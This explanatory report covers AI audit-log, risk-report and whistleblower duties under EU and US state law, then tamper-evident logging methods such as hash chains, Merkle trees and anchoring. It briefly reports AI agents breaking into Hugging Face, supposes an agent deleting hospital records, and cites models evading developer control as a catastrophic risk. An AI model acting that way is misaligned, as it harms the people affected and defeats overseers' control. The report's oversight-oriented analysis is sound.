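# Audit Logs, Whistleblower Protections and Catastrophic Risk Reports: Procedural Duties for AI Developers and Operators

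## What the three duties are and whom they bind

Procedural duties in artificial intelligence (AI) law are obligations to record, disclose or report information, or to let other people report it. They do not specify how safe a system has to be. A company may have to keep an audit log, an automatic, time-ordered record of what a system did and what people did to it. It may have to publish or file an assessment of catastrophic risk before it releases a model. It may also have to let its workers report dangers without retaliation. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted some mix of these duties since 2024.

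The three duties exist because the people who know most about an AI model's dangers work for the company that profits from it. They ran the tests, and they know what the company did about the bad results. Regulators, customers and people the system has harmed see only the finished product and whatever the company chose to publish, which is often not much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert study requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. On average, they scored 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for what they did about those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap with their own tests, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and researchers who go ahead risk a ban or a lawsuit.

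Low scores for openness do not prove that anyone is hiding a danger, but Bommasani and colleagues cite older industries as evidence that companies sometimes do. Tobacco manufacturers confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, yet told the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Although AI companies have the same incentive to hide dangers, Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to them, and note that many have advocated transparency.

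### How a procedural duty differs from other rules

California's building code caps the height of a stair at 7.5 inches. This is a safety standard. A public body sets the limit, and anyone can check it with a tape measure. Under a licensing system, an official must weigh the evidence and approve a product before it can go on the market. Under liability, a company pays after the harm has happened. This can be very slow. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the big American tobacco companies did not settle with the states until 1998, for some $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

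Standards, licensing and liability are all hard to apply to advanced AI. A standard needs an agreed measurement, but Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods of testing models as "nascent and ad hoc". A licensing office needs the same measurement and staff able to judge it. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, which makes it a poor starting point when the concern is catastrophe.

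A procedural duty requires less of the state because officials do not have to know the right answer. The company has to write down its own answer and show it. However, a developer could report a grave risk accurately, release the model anyway, and still comply with the reporting duty.

The American statutes qualify that slightly. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it, so they are bound by a standard, though one they wrote themselves. From January 2027, Illinois also bars them from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state charges a fee. The requirement resembles a licence, but no official decides whether the model is safe.

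The effect of a duty also depends heavily on how much it requires a company to disclose. When the United States first regulated cigarettes, in 1966, it required only one line on the packet, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for exactly that, and the line revealed almost nothing of what they knew.

### Why legislators chose to trust but verify

Before SB 53, California considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a means of shutting their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. The veto led to the creation of the expert group, which reported in June 2025.

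The group borrowed the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review. Legislators who act early may write useless or unnecessary rules, but proof may not arrive until after the damage is done. The group therefore proposed laws that produce evidence. Under this approach, which it called "trust but verify", the state would let companies design their own safeguards, since they understand the technology best, but would make them disclose what they are doing and give other people the means to check. The group argued that the cost would be modest because companies already produce much of the information for internal use. Critics object that disclosure can become an empty ritual, which they call "transparency washing". In response, the group recommended making the disclosures public, so that journalists and academics could do some of the checking, and planning in advance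 how officials would use what they learned.

The legislature cited the group in the findings of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The findings also justify a legal requirement on the grounds that, although the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

A year later, *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with a Carnegie Endowment team under Scott Singer, restates the same reasoning as a guide for the officials who must now apply the law. So far, the law is weaker on verification. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Some of the uncertainty has also gone since the law passed. Ziosi points to models that have found and exploited unknown software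 flaws, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the reasoning rests on uncertainty, it weakens as more becomes known. *Trust but Verify* accepts this, treating SB 53 as a first step and calling for stronger outside evaluation to follow.

### What each duty supplies

Suppose an AI agent, running unattended on a hospital's network, deletes patient records. The log would record the commands it ran, when it ran them, and whose account it used. The developer's risk report, from months earlier, would show whether anyone had tested for such behaviour and what they concluded. If a manager had cut the tests short to meet a launch date, neither document is likely to include that, so someone who was there would have to report it.

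Each source has its own weakness. A log contains only what its designers chose to record, and an operator with something to hide may try to edit it. The company writes its own risk report. A worker sees only part of the business and can be wrong about it. The best argument for imposing the duties together is that investigators who have all three sources can check each against the others.

### Developers, deployers and the two thresholds

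A developer is whoever trains an AI model or builds an AI system and puts it on the market; EU law says "provider". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with software it bought. EU law places duties on both. The frontier AI laws of the three American states reach only developers, and few of those. In its account of New York's law, the RAISE Act, the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which merely use, license, host or build on other people's models fall outside it. (The verb "deploy" can mislead here. In these statutes it means making a model available to a third party, which is something developers do.)

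The states set two thresholds. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days of continuous work to reach that figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 2 × 10^25 to refine the model exceeds the threshold.

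A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small developer with a high-revenue parent counts as large. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties.

There is no official list of these companies yet. Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will each publish the names of large frontier developers that file disclosure statements. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies the Illinois law is aimed at. Google, Meta and xAI very probably qualify too, given their revenue and the scale of their training, but outsiders cannot be certain because developers seldom publish exact computing totals.

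Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues used "frontier models" to mean the most capable ones. They included R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that reaching a given level of performance was taking less and less computing. A capable model could therefore fall below the computing threshold. The California legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027.

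### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois use virtually the same definition. In the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a *catastrophic risk* has to be both foreseeable and material. It is the risk that a frontier developer, through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

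- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts, with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Illinois adds, in its section on penalties, that a fall in share value is not damage to property.

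This definition is narrow in some respects. If a model helped swindlers take $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, the single-incident test would exclude the $2 billion loss. The second item requires an absence of human oversight, so it doesn't cover an attack in which a hacker directs the model through every step. But the words "development, storage, use" bring in models that a company runs only on its own premises, before any customer has seen them.

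### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use. A *high-risk AI system* either has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The harm may be to a single person, such as someone denied a job because of a faulty ranking. A small hiring tool can therefore be high-risk in Europe even if it falls far below every American threshold.

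In July 2026 the EU narrowed the category and postponed its rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, software counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count, even inside a regulated machine. The regulation also postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blamed the late arrival of technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies for a heavier compliance burden than they had expected. The AI Act's logging duties are part of the high-risk rules, so they are postponed too.

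### The main laws and their dates

| Law | Signed | In force | Audit logs | Risk reports | Worker protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024, applying in stages; high-risk rules December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | In part, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, through the EU Whistleblower Directive |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
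| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | No | Yes | Yes |

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, gives the Illinois signing date. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the staggered start dates and New York's lack of whistleblower provisions.

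None of the four laws imposes all three duties in full. The state statutes make developers keep some documents, such as the unredacted versions of what they publish, for five years, but these are not automatic records of what a model did. The AI Act comes closest because it covers all three duties to some extent, but it splits them between different companies. The maker of a hiring tool will have to build in logging but owes no report on catastrophic risk. The developer of a very capable general-purpose model must assess its systemic risks, but the Model Report on the results comes from a voluntary code of practice and goes to the European AI Office. The logging rules apply to that developer only if it also supplies a high-risk system.

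In December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three state laws in force, and the only logging duties in the table do not take effect for at least another year.

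## What the law requires AI systems to record

Of the four laws, only the EU's AI Act has rules on audit logs, and these rules start to apply in December 2027. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the articles as amended in July 2026. The amendments did not change the wording on logs.

### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 is a rule about design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime, so the developer has to build the recording in before the system goes on the market. The article contains no general list of events. It requires enough of them for someone to trace how the system worked, to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and it names three uses that the logs have to serve:

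- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has changed it so much that its original assessment no longer holds;
- helping the developer monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in daily use.

The law sets a fixed list of log fields for only one kind of system, *remote biometric identification*. These systems recognise people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by matching faces in a railway station against a watchlist. They must log the start and end of each period of use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The names matter because Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law waives this for police, migration,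 border or asylum work. Since the list covers only input that produced a match, a log kept to the minimum would help someone investigate a false match, but not a case where the system missed a wanted person.

Article 19 requires developers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Neither article requires a company to obtain logs that it does not already control. A hospital that runs a system on its own servers will hold most of the logs, but if it uses the developer's cloud service, the developer probably will. Where relevant, the developer must explain in its instructions how a deployer can collect, store and interpret logs.

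A company must keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can change this period. Article 18 requires the developer to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management records, any decisions by outside assessors and the formal declaration of conformity until ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority that opened an investigation in the system's fourth year could therefore read how the developer had designed it, but might find logs from only the last six months of its operation.

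Under Article 21, a developer must give an authority access to any logs the developer controls if the authority sends a reasoned request. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there who can provide the same access. Article 21 does not cover deployers, who have a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities. Because companies do not file their logs with the state, the arrangement depends on an authority hearing of a problem early enough to request them.

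The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Cars, aircraft and several other kinds of product have their own safety laws, and the logging articles do not apply directly to AI inside them. For a further group of regulated products, the text in Osborne Clarke gives the European Commission a new power to limit many of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where the product's own law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how.

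### What the draft standards add

Article 12 leaves developers to work out which events are relevant. Two draft technical standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, give more detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international committee writes the technical specification, and the European committee builds on it and ties it to the Act. International and European standards bodies have cooperated in this way since 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice.

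*prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated for comment, states that a log entry can contain a timestamp, a label for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself, and the event's severity. The draft groups the triggers for an entry into three categories. The first is events in ordinary operation, such as a software error, a user's request or an unusual input. The second is events detected by automated monitoring, such as an attack, unwanted bias or *model drift*, a gradual change in how well a model fits its data. The third is events in human oversight, such as an operator's intervention.

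Under the draft, a developer chooses which of these events to record according to risk, and can log more often when the risk rises, for instance during a cyberattack. It has to justify these choices in the technical documentation, along with the accuracy of its timestamps and what the system does if the log's memory fills up. An auditor can then test the developer's reasons, including those for leaving out a category of event.

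CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) defines *traceability* under Article 12 of the Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, in enough detail for the developer or an authority to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A list of outputs would not meet this definition without a record of which version produced them. Under the draft, an event can also be an expected change that fails to happen, such as an alarm that stays off.

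The same draft could lengthen the retention period. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the developer has to keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Six months would often be too short. If a system wrongly ranked someone as unsuitable for an organ transplant, that person might not learn of the error for years.

Neither standard is final as of December 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in the spring, as Smith reported, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by an EU-funded standards project, still shows it at that stage. The European draft opened for comment on 28 May 2026, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), a notice from Serbia's standards institute. That was more than 15 months after its due date. CEN gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

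A published standard takes full legal effect only after the European Commission checks it against the Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a developer who follows the standard has met the corresponding legal requirement. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that EN 18286, the standard for quality management, was listed in October 2026. No standard for logging has been listed.

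The standards bodies have tried to make up time by giving up some debate. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI drafts could skip the formal vote after a positive round of comments, with those comments held for the next version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters for logging in particular because Article 12 leaves so much of the practical content to standards committees.

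### A bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company and runs it on its own servers. The system sends error and performance reports back to the company. Scoring people's creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use under the Act. The software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The Act does not name specific events that a credit-scoring system must log, so the list below follows from the three uses in Article 12 and the triggers in the draft standards.

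| Event | What the log would hold | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system scores an application | Time, model version, data used, score | Bank | As financial services law requires |
| A loan officer overrides the score | Time, officer, original score, new decision | Bank | As financial services law requires |
| An input looks wrong, such as a monthly income of €4 million | The value and what the system did with it | Bank | As financial services law requires |
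| Monitoring detects drift or a gap between groups of applicants | The measurement and the alert | Bank; developer for the reports it receives | Bank as above; developer at least six months |
| The software fails | Error code, severity, steps to recover | Bank; developer for the reports it receives | Bank as above; developer at least six months |
| The developer issues a new model version | Old and new version, time of the change | Both | Bank as above; developer at least six months |

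The bank's period differs because Article 26(6) requires financial institutions to keep AI logs as part of their documentation under EU financial services law, and that law sets the period. The developer must also keep the design documents for ten years. If the bank had built the system itself, or had bought one and substantially modified it, the bank would also have the developer's duties.

An applicant whom the bank refused in March 2028 might complain in November. The bank should still have the score and the data behind it, but the software company might already have deleted a report that the system was malfunctioning the week of the refusal. If the same person had applied for a job instead, the special rule for financial firms would not cover the employer. It could delete its logs after six months unless the system's use in hiring, or another law, called for keeping them longer.

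Similarly, a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law meets the AI Act's duty to monitor the system. Much of the protection for borrowers will therefore depend on how banking supervisors apply rules that mostly predate the Act.

### Whether the logs have to be tamper-proof

Article 12 of the Act requires a system to be able to record events, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the records. These articles don't use the word "immutable" or any equivalent, though vendors and commentators often describe AI audit logs that way. A bank could comply with all three articles while storing its logs in an ordinary file that its own staff can edit.

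Falsifying a log probably breaches the duty to keep it. Articles 19 and 26 refer to logs that the system "automatically generated", and once an employee has rewritten an entry, the company no longer has the log that the system generated. Article 15 gives weaker support for this reading, because it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, whereas the person with most reason to change a log usually works for the company that holds it. Even if falsification is a breach, nothing in these articles requires a company to store logs in a way that makes changes detectable.

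The draft standards go somewhat further. Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. In CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970, logging *can* include a check that nobody has tampered with the data, and entries *should* be recorded in a way that ensures data integrity over time. An organisation *shall* identify its own security requirements for integrity and confidentiality, and protect information with the different purposes of logging in mind. A company could meet these requirements without making its logs tamper-evident.

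According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft also includes a governance scheme that determines who may read, write or delete logs. This limits the number of people who could alter a record, though those with permission still could. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, has a clause on log protection and defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". But even a strict clause would not make the standard legally binding, because developers may show compliance with Article 12 by other means.

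A proposed change to ETSI's *EN 304 621*, a draft European standard for network management software, offers clearer wording. It would require products to "generate tamper-evident audit logs for administrative actions", including logins and changes to privileges, credentials or settings. The stated reason is that such software has privileged control over everything connected to it. An AI agent with an administrator's password can have the same kind of control.

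American stockbrokers have worked under a stricter rule for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep core accounts such as ledgers for six years and many other records, including business correspondence, for three. When the SEC allowed electronic storage in 1997, it required a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format, which the industry calls "write once, read many". At first, firms mostly used optical discs to comply. In 2003 the SEC also accepted ordinary storage, provided that built-in hardware and software controls prevented anyone from overwriting a record before its retention period ended.

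Firms do their daily business on systems in which records change all the time, so the write-once rule led many of them to maintain a second archive just to satisfy the SEC. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, which lets a firm use a system that allows changes if the firm keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must allow the firm to re-create the original record.

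Write-once storage prevents changes to a record, whereas the audit trail reveals them. The trail also needs protection, often with cryptography, because an administrator who can edit both the record and the trail could change a record without leaving a sign. Under either option, a regulator can enforce the rule before anyone has falsified anything. In December 2016 FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for not keeping records in the write-once format. FINRA did not have to prove that anyone had altered a record, because failing to use the format was itself a breach. An authority that found a bank's logs in an editable file would have a much harder case under the AI Act.

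The SEC's rule covers trade records and correspondence, which are far more uniform than the workings of an AI system. That difference matters much more for deciding what to record than for preserving it. The 2022 alternative would suit AI logs quite well because it lets the firm choose the technology.

### What the American frontier laws make developers keep

The three state laws require developers to keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but not system logs. A developer may redact parts of its frameworks and reports, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, and has to explain the redactions only as far as it can. An investigator could use the unredacted copies to check whether something withheld as a trade secret was actually an embarrassing test result.

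New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record the specific tests they ran on a frontier model, and the results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Amendments in March 2026 removed this requirement when they replaced most of the act with text modelled on California's law.

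This made outside checking harder. An unredacted report contains the company's conclusion from its tests, but outsiders could have used the test records to repeat the tests and check that conclusion. Unlike audit logs, the test records covered what a developer did before release and would not have shown what the model did once people were using it.

The state laws give developers an indirect reason to keep logs, because they must report critical safety incidents and will struggle to describe one without a record of it. But the developer decides what to log, how long to keep it and whether to protect it from changes. The AI Act's logging rules do not fill this gap for a new frontier model that its developer is still testing internally, because the model is not yet on the market. The American definition of catastrophic risk, however, expressly includes a developer's own use.

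### Whether anyone will read the logs

Companies object that logging everything is very expensive and produces records that nobody reads. The introduction to CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 supports part of this objection. Logging makes a system larger, more complex and more expensive, and can slow it down. The benefits depend on good data and on staff with the tools and skill to interpret it. Larger logs also contain more personal information, which the company has to protect.

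The cost varies widely between systems. A bank that scores a million applications a year and stores 10 kilobytes for each needs about 10 gigabytes a year, less than a cheap phone can store. An AI agent that works for days on a large network produces far more data, and checking what it did takes skilled people. The objection is reasonable for such systems, but the law does not require a record of everything. Article 12 covers events relevant to its three uses, and under the draft standard, developers are to choose what to record according to risk.

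A log can be useful even if nobody routinely reads it. Shops keep security-camera footage, most of which hardly anyone watches, because they may need it after a theft. Unread logs can serve investigations in the same way, but they are less useful for monitoring, the purpose of two of the three uses in Article 12, because a log gives no warning unless someone checks it. Software can do some of the checking by raising an alert when errors or approval rates move outside a set range. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their systems but does not specify how often they must review the logs. The draft standard would require the technical documentation to recommend a frequency.

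When a company chooses which events to log by risk, it can cover only the risks it has thought of, and the same draft acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The European draft therefore requires developers to keep reassessing which events to log. This helps with future incidents but cannot recover what the system has already failed to record. Recording every decision avoids the problem, and it makes sense for an ordinary scoring tool because storage is so cheap. The case for recording every command is even stronger for an agent with access to other people's systems, because its mistakes are harder to predict, although it will cost much more.

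## How a log can be made to show tampering

A company that keeps a full log still has to convince an investigator that nobody edited it afterwards. The AI Act's logging articles do not prescribe a way to do this. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1990s, and the main techniques are simple to check and take little computing power. Most of them depend on hash functions.

A *hash function* turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice in prototypes of AI audit logs, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, but even a tiny change to the input gives a very different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor who wrote down the hash of a file last year can check whether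 today's file is identical without having kept a copy.

### Hash chains

Storing a hash beside each entry is not enough, because anyone who changes the entry can replace its hash too. A *hash chain* makes this harder, because each hash depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the value stored with entry i. The software joins the previous value to the new entry and hashes the result. The first entry has no previous value, so the software uses a fixed one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log of this kind for events in a model's lifecycle, such as approval for release, and uses the word "GENESIS" as the fixed value.

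Suppose the AI agent that deleted a hospital's patient records left 1,000 log entries, and entry 400 is the deletion command. A manager changes it to a harmless search. The altered entry no longer produces the stored value h(400). If the manager also replaces h(400), h(401) is wrong, because the software calculated it from the old h(400). Each further replacement makes the next value wrong, up to h(1000). An auditor who recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the first value that doesn't match, and so where the manager interfered.

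To hide the change, the manager has to replace all 601 values from h(400) to h(1000). The last value therefore depends on every entry in the log. If an auditor noted h(1000) on the day of the incident, checking the log against that value will reveal any later change to the 1,000 entries.

A hash chain on its own is weakest at its final entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions at ten places. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against.

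### Merkle trees

Long chains are slow to check. To prove that one old entry belongs to a chain, a company must give the auditor enough data to recalculate every value from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events; their own design needed 3 kilobytes.

The design is a version of the *Merkle tree*, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. That final hash is the *root*. For a log of eight entries, the tree looks like this:

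```
                       root
                /               \
           H1234                 H5678
          /     \               /     \
       H12       H34         H56       H78
      /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
     H1   H2   H3   H4     H5   H6   H7   H8
```

H3 is the hash of entry 3, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together, and H1234 is the hash of H12 and H34. The root, H1234, depends on every entry, as the last value of a chain does.

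Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants to know whether the entry 3 that the company has just produced is genuine. The company supplies three more hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor then does four calculations:

1. Hash entry 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678 to get the root.

If the result matches the root the auditor already had, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the company issued that root. This is an *inclusion proof*, and the auditor does not need to see the other seven entries.

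Three 32-byte hashes total 96 bytes. Each time the log doubles in length, the tree gains a level and the proof needs one more hash. Doubling a single entry 20 times gives 1,048,576 entries, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a company has only added to its log since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor noted the log's root, H1234, when it had four entries. The log now has eight entries and a new root. The company supplies H5678, and the auditor hashes the old root with it. If the result is the new root, the first four entries have not changed. If someone had altered entry 3 between the visits, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the company could not find a value that gave the new root when hashed with the old one.

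When the earlier log did not end so neatly, the proof needs a few more hashes. Under the limit given in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, a log of a million entries needs at most 21. The document describes the best-known use of Merkle trees, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check that a site is genuine. A website's owner can watch these logs for certificates wrongly issued in its name. The system now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same method to the actions of AI agents.

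### Why an outsider must hold the latest head

The latest value of a chain, or the root of a tree, is the log's *head*. Every check described so far compares the log with a head from an earlier date. If the company has the only copy of the old head, it can change an entry, recalculate everything after it and hand over a log that passes every check. A company could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 22 seconds at the speed of *AuditWeave* (2026), a prototype for recording AI-assisted work that processed about 44,600 events a second on one processor core.

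*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes keeping an agent's log on a separate machine, acknowledges that someone with full access to the database could rewrite the entire table, and that only a copy of the head held elsewhere would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when a company runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the company.

The solution is *anchoring*, in which the company sends the latest head at regular intervals to someone it does not control. A head is only 32 bytes long and does not disclose the entries. The company digitally signs the head together with the time and the number of entries, producing a *signed tree head*, so it cannot later deny issuing the head. If the company cannot produce a consistency proof between two signed heads, whoever holds them has evidence that it rewrote the log.

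A company could also keep two versions of its log and show one to the regulator and the other to a customer. Both would pass the checks, since each is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could get around their checks this way. Crosby and Wallach recommend that the people who receive signed heads compare them, or that the company publish its heads where everyone sees the same ones. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparison with an outside anchor detected all ten forked logs, while hash chains and Merkle trees alone detected none.

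An anchor also dates the log. A company can set its own clock wrongly, by accident or on purpose, so an outside service called a *timestamping authority* adds the time to a hash of the log and signs both. The signature proves that the log existed in that form no later than the stated time, but not when the logged events happened, because the company could have invented old entries just before submitting the hash.

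Anchoring does not protect entries made since the last anchor, so a longer interval leaves more entries exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of one option, a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation can easily rewrite. For an agent that takes one action a second, they assumed an anchor every 100 actions, which leaves at most 100 seconds of entries exposed. At the fees they assumed, anchoring 100,000 actions this way would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring every ten actions on the cheaper network would cut the maximum exposure to ten seconds and cost $22.95.

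They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed on an intermediary they both trust. Otherwise, a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler. For a bank or hospital, the regulator is an obvious recipient, and sending it the log's latest head every hour would cost almost nothing.

Someone also has to check the log against the anchors. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit it. Their system assumes at least one auditor who cannot be corrupted, and it makes audits efficient enough to run often.

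### Write-once storage and forward-secure keys

Hashes can reveal that someone deleted part of a log, but they cannot bring the entries back. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper on which much later work builds, Schneier and Kelsey concluded that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires write-once storage, like the optical discs that American brokers used. Schneier and Kelsey gave recordable CDs, write-once disks and paper as examples. Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through American computer networks in the 1980s, had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

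The modern equivalent is object-locked cloud storage, which prevents files from being deleted or overwritten before a set date. It suits anchors well, as *aiAuthZ* suggests, because heads are small. But the protection depends on how trustworthy the device or the cloud company is. Crosby and Wallach pointed out this weakness in commercial write-once products.

Write-once storage also protects an entry only after it arrives. An attacker who has just taken over a computer may be able to alter entries that are still waiting in its memory. Some systems close this gap with special hardware that stores each event as it occurs. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider such systems impractical for general use because most computers and cloud services lack the hardware. The systems also slow a busy computer badly because it has to wait for them to store each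 entry.

Schneier and Kelsey's own method protects the entries that are already on a computer when an intruder takes it over. The computer starts with a secret key, A(0), and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the computer uses its current key to calculate a *message authentication code*, a kind of hash that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one:

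A(j+1) = H(A(j))

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Reversing a hash function is not practical, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge codes for altered versions of the first 500 entries. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from A(0) and use them to check all the codes. Such keys are called *forward-secure*. They do not protect later entries, because the intruder then controls what the computer writes.

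The way authentication codes are stored can undermine the scheme. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues describe an earlier system that kept its codes in readable form beside the log entries. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and restore an older code, so that the log appeared to end there. The researchers' own system, Nitro, encrypts the codes it stores.

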